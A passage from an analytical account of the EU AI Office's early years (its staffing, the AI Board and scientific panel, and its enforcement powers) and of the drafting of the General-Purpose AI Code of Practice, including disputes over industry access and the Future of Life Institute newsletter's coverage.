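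FLI advertised the technology posts on its website in the spring, in *The AI Office is hiring*, and Jones posted the legal and policy jobs there on the same day as #67. Three days before #54, FLI also published *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024) there to encourage people to apply. It argued that the Office, unlike the safety institutes in other countries, could force companies to correct or withdraw a model, and that a new organisation would offer early chances to lead.

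This coverage helped readers, who got timely notice of jobs they might otherwise have missed. It also helped FLI, which had campaigned for the chapter on general-purpose models and needed a competent Office to make it effective. The newsletter might also have attracted more applicants who shared FLI's concern about extreme risks, but we don't know how many people applied because of it, and the Commission decided whom to hire. This seems a fairly benign form of influence, and much easier for readers to see than a slant in the choice of news.

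In Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Uuk called the hiring delays "concerning" and said that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Transformer disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher.

### The bodies around the Office

The Office shares its work with the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. Uuk made the Board's first meeting, on 19 June, the headline of #55. Senior delegates from every member state discussed how to organise national supervision, what the Board should produce first and how to choose its leadership. The European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's own privacy watchdog), Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attended as observers. Like the Office, the Board started work before the Act was in force. Member states had about another year to name their regulators, so governments sent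 other representatives in the meantime.

The Parliament has no seat on the Board, so it kept watch from outside through the monitoring group led by Benifei and McNamara. Uuk reported in #57 that Benifei was particularly worried the Commission might apply the Act's transparency rules badly.

The main item in #64, on 28 October, was the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities. The panel can prompt the Commission to place a model under the extra duties, even if it is below the computing threshold, by formally alerting the Office to a systemic risk. Members with ties to AI companies could therefore do a lot of damage, both through their advice and by staying silent. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the campaign group ICCL to Gross dated 24 September, asked the Commission to check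 all candidates carefully because AI companies had invested heavily in academic research.

Uuk reported the Commission's draft rules for the panel while they were open for comment, from 18 October to 15 November. He covered the adopted rules in #73 in March 2025 and the call for 60 members in #80 that June. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to be independent of AI providers. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

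### Capacity and powers by 2026

The Office reached its planned size slowly. It had 100 staff in May 2025, according to Kroet, and more than 125 that autumn, according to Transformer. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites a 2026 parliamentary answer that put the total above 140, with more than 40 in the safety unit. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

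Transformer blamed the delay on slow procedures, the citizenship requirement, pressure to balance nationalities, and pay. Recent vacancies offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. McNamara, from the Parliament's monitoring group, said that such salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. The British institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, had about 250 staff by August 2025. The Centre for Future Generations put the institute's initial funding at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46.5 million. However, the institute had no comparable law to enforce, so its head start was in research and testing.

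The Commission also decided to buy in expertise. The lead item in issue #77 of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, in May 2025, was a planned tender worth €9.08 million. Five of its six lots each covered a type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. Contractors would model these risks, build tests and monitor changes. The sixth lot was for software to run evaluations of AI agents. Using contractors could fill gaps faster than recruitment, but the Office would still need enough specialists of its own to judge their results.

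Providers had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not use the Office's powers to compel them to cooperate until 2 August 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic's Mythos model led the Polish MEP Piotr Müller to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, replied that from August providers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

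According to FLI's guide for job-seekers, the Office first asks a provider for documents and test results. If these are inadequate, it can open a structured dialogue about the provider's tests and safeguards, and then evaluate the model itself. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers that refuse access can be fined.

In July 2026, days before these powers took effect, the Commission invited applications for about 40 more enforcement posts during 2027. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists technologists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, some of whom would join teams investigating possible breaches. But the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the EU had not yet agreed its 2027 budget.

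## Starting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Act only outlines the duties of general-purpose AI providers. For example, every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, but the Act does not settle how detailed the summary should be. The Code of Practice was meant to fill such gaps. Independent experts wrote it, and the AI Office organised the work while still hiring most of its own staff.

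### What Article 56 requires

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written. FLI's website carries the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*. A code should cover at least the duties in Article 53, which apply to every general-purpose provider, and those in Article 55, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The article lists four subjects in particular:

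- how providers keep the required information about their models up to date
- how much detail they give in the summary of training content
- what kinds of systemic risk exist at EU level, and where they come from
- how providers assess, manage and document these risks, in proportion to their severity and probability

A code should also contain clear objectives and commitments, with performance indicators where appropriate. Participating providers should report regularly to the Office. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can sign up to the Article 53 duties alone.

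Signing the Code is voluntary. myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* allows providers of models with systemic risk to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for meeting the law. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. A code offers less protection than a standard, because only a standard brings a legal presumption that the provider complies. But a signatory has a much better idea of what evidence the Office expects. When the Code came out in July 2025, Uuk listed its advantages in #82 as less administrative work and greater legal certainty.

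Providers also had reason to want the drafting to succeed, because the Commission could write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. The original Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus on AI removed this second power in 2026, as the amended paragraph on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows. The same paragraph makes the Commission responsible for judging whether a code covers the duties, after taking the AI Board's opinion. The AI Office and the Board previously shared that task.

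### Who would take part

Article 56 says the AI Office "may invite" all providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". The accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116*, uses weaker wording for the others, whom the Office "could, where appropriate, consult". Nobody had a right to take part, and the Office was largely free to decide how widely to consult beyond the providers.

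Uuk opened issue #56, on 8 July 2024, with a letter from seven MEPs to the AI Office. Brando Benifei, Svenja Hahn, Kateřina Konečná, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kosma Złotowski objected that the Commission planned to involve only providers at first, which might let these companies define the practices themselves. Uuk noted that POLITICO had published the letter behind a paywall.

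The MEPs wanted companies, civil society and academics to take part. They warned that leaving the work to dominant companies could produce "a restricted and short-sighted perspective", according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024).

The Commission answered within days. Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 11 July, in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*, that Commissioner Thierry Breton had promised an open call for participants, including civil society, academics and copyright holders. It is hard to tell how much the letter changed. The MEPs had complained about the "initial" stage, so the Commission may always have intended to bring in others later. But the open call let outsiders take part from the start, as the seven MEPs had asked.

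On 30 July the call opened, with a deadline of 25 August, and the Commission began a six-week public consultation on what the Code should contain. On 8 August industry associations complained that the consultation ran through the summer holidays, when they could not easily collect their members' views, and asked for at least two more weeks. Kroet (2024), in *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation*, counted ten signatories, including DOT Europe, BSA and CCIA. In #59 Uuk, following Euractiv, counted eleven and mentioned Allied for Startups and national associations from France, Germany and Poland.

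The Commission extended the deadline by eight days, from 10 to 18 September, though the associations had wanted two weeks. Uuk's issue of 19 August gave readers 30 days' notice of the new date. The extension also helped campaign groups and academics, who had the same holidays and usually fewer staff. But it left only 12 days between the last replies and the start of drafting.

### How the drafting was to work

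The Commission had nine months from the Act's entry into force, and European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) said the process therefore had to be "efficient and streamlined". IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the plan:

1. All eligible participants would meet online in a Code plenary in September. This was a meeting of the people involved in the drafting, and had nothing to do with the plenary of the European Parliament.
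2. Participants would join one or more of four working groups. Each group would meet three times to discuss drafts, and participants could comment at the meeting or in writing within two weeks.
3. Chairs and vice-chairs would combine these comments with the consultation replies and revise the text.
4. In each round, the providers would also have separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The Office promised to make the minutes available to everyone in the Code plenary.
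5. The chairs would present the final version at a closing plenary in April 2025, where providers could say whether they expected to use it.

After that, the Office and the AI Board would assess whether the Code was adequate. The plan allowed for four rounds of drafting in all.

Outsiders could therefore take part, but with less access than providers. The Commission justified this by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". This is a fair reason to consult them closely, since they would have to carry out the measures and knew most about what was practical. But their greater access later caused more trouble than any other part of the plan.

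### The launch on 30 September

On 16 September, Uuk reported in #61 that nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals around the world had applied to take part, and that the Office was still checking their eligibility. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reports that the consultation drew almost 430 replies from providers, companies that build on their models, academics, civil society and rights holders.

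Issue #62 came out on the day of the first Code plenary. It was titled "Code of Practice Launched", although its summary line still described the meeting as scheduled. In #63, on 14 October, Uuk relayed an account of the meeting by Wulff Wold of Euractiv. Nearly 1,000 people attended online, the Commission shared its list of chairs and vice-chairs, and officials presented the first results of the consultation. Providers disagreed with the other respondents about how much data to disclose and about risk assessment measures.

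Uuk put that disagreement in the issue's summary line. Both subjects, data and risk, remained in dispute until the end. Authors' organisations wanted to know which works the companies had used. Nina George of the European Writers' Council later argued that without "full title-by-title transparency" writers could neither complain nor check whether companies respected their opt-outs. Companies resisted copyright measures they thought would force them to prove their innocence. The dispute over risk was about which harms every provider of a very capable model would have to look for.

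According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office developed its template for the public summary of training content separately from the Code, but participants in the Code could comment on the outline until 31 January 2025.

### The chairs and vice-chairs

The Office chose thirteen of the independent experts who had applied, based on expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. The table follows the Commission's list, as IEU Monitoring reprinted it.

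| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, ELLIS Alicante Foundation (transparency); Alexander Peukert, Goethe University Frankfurt (copyright) | Rishi Bommasani, Stanford (transparency); Céline Castets-Renard, University of Ottawa (copyright) |
| 2. Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, independent systems designer |
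| 3. Technical measures to reduce risks | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, Cambridge |
| 4. Risk management and governance within providers | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Markus Anderljung, Center for a New American Security; Anka Reuel, Stanford |

Three of the four groups worked on systemic risk, and several of their members had experience testing or governing advanced AI. Rajkumar had co-founded the British AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl had worked at DeepMind before helping to build the institute's technical team. Privitera was the lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The Office probably needed this outside help badly, because its own senior safety and science posts were still vacant.

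The chairs did not have to be EU citizens. Bengio and Rajkumar are Canadian, and Bommasani is American. Before the Commission announced the names, three MEPs had questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The appointments largely resolved the concern about expertise, but the timing was tight because the thirteen had about five weeks to produce a draft.

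### Four drafts in nine months

Uuk had told readers to expect the first draft around 3 November, but it came out on 14 November. Lacourt (2024), in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a foundation for more detailed work, with open questions where the chairs wanted advice. The chairs proposed measures proportionate to the risks and to the size of the provider, with simpler options for small companies and exemptions for some open-source models. They also wanted the Code to suit future models, which meant leaving some requirements flexible.

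The draft appeared two days after #65, so Uuk could not report it until #66, on 2 December. By then the working groups had already discussed it. Participants would have received the draft from the Office, but readers who relied on the newsletter learned of it 18 days after it appeared. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the draft.

Two weeks later, Uuk opened #67 with a critique by Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They thought the transparency measures were mostly well aimed and the copyright measures promising. Their main criticism was that the list of systemic risks focused too much on remote hazards at the expense of more immediate ones. Leading with an argument against FLI's own priorities is better evidence of fairness than including industry complaints about cost, which any newsletter on the Act would have had to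 report.

The second draft, on 19 December, divided risks into two classes. Providers would have to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, but would only have to consider additional risks. The third draft, published nearly a month late on 11 March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination into the second class and softened several copyright measures. For example, a duty to check other companies' datasets for copyright became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. These details come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying.

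The drafters then missed the legal deadline of 2 May. The Commission had extended the consultations because participants asked for more time, according to issue #77 of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) blamed the delay partly on growing criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The two explanations are compatible, since the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission in April opposing the Code, and some of the participants who asked for more time may well have been companies that wanted changes.

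### Publication and signatures

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the deadline and 23 days before the rules began to apply. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form on which providers can document their models, and the copyright chapter helps them set up a policy for complying with copyright law. Both are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

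On the day of publication, it was still unclear which companies would sign, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Google's signature was a gain for the Commission because the company had earlier cast doubt on whether it would join. The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August.

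Benifei said that providers had won "important concessions" and now had no excuse for not following the Code. With McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak, he also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency provisions and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four of the five had signed the letter of July 2024 and had got the open process they wanted, but they were still unhappy with the text.

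### Who had the better access

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that the other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued instead that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages", mainly because of the separate workshops.

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list for the workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and the Office normally considered the top ten. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, there was no chat, and people could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third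 draft, when, she said, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any favouritism, telling Euronews that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own plan, which gave providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Commission admitted civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return.

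Google was right about the numbers. If fifteen companies made up nearly half the list, there were only about thirty providers among several hundred organisations. But the chairs decided what to write, and participants did not vote on it, so time with the chairs mattered more than having many allies in a crowded online meeting. The providers could also refuse to sign. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and that the drafters therefore had to offer enough to get them.

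It is less clear that the workshops themselves weakened the Code. The strongest evidence of influence is that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for discrimination to be made an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. However, they made this request in papers they sent to member states, which they could have done without the workshops. Pressure from Washington and the Commission's own wish to reduce regulation were also pushing towards a weaker Code. The Office's handling of the minutes was a more straightforward failure. It had promised to share them with all participants, but the investigators' sources said that it had not. If so, the other participants could not know what the companies had asked for or respond to it.

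The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the Office run the process, and took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank CEPS, which was also in the consortium. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the consultants organised meetings and also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

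Uuk covered the investigation in #77, on the Future of Life Institute's newsletter page, as the first item under "Analyses". He included Google's complaint and, in the next item, the Commission's denial. The investigators had also quoted Uuk, who told them that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". He did not mention in the issue that he had been quoted, which readers would have needed to know to judge his summary.
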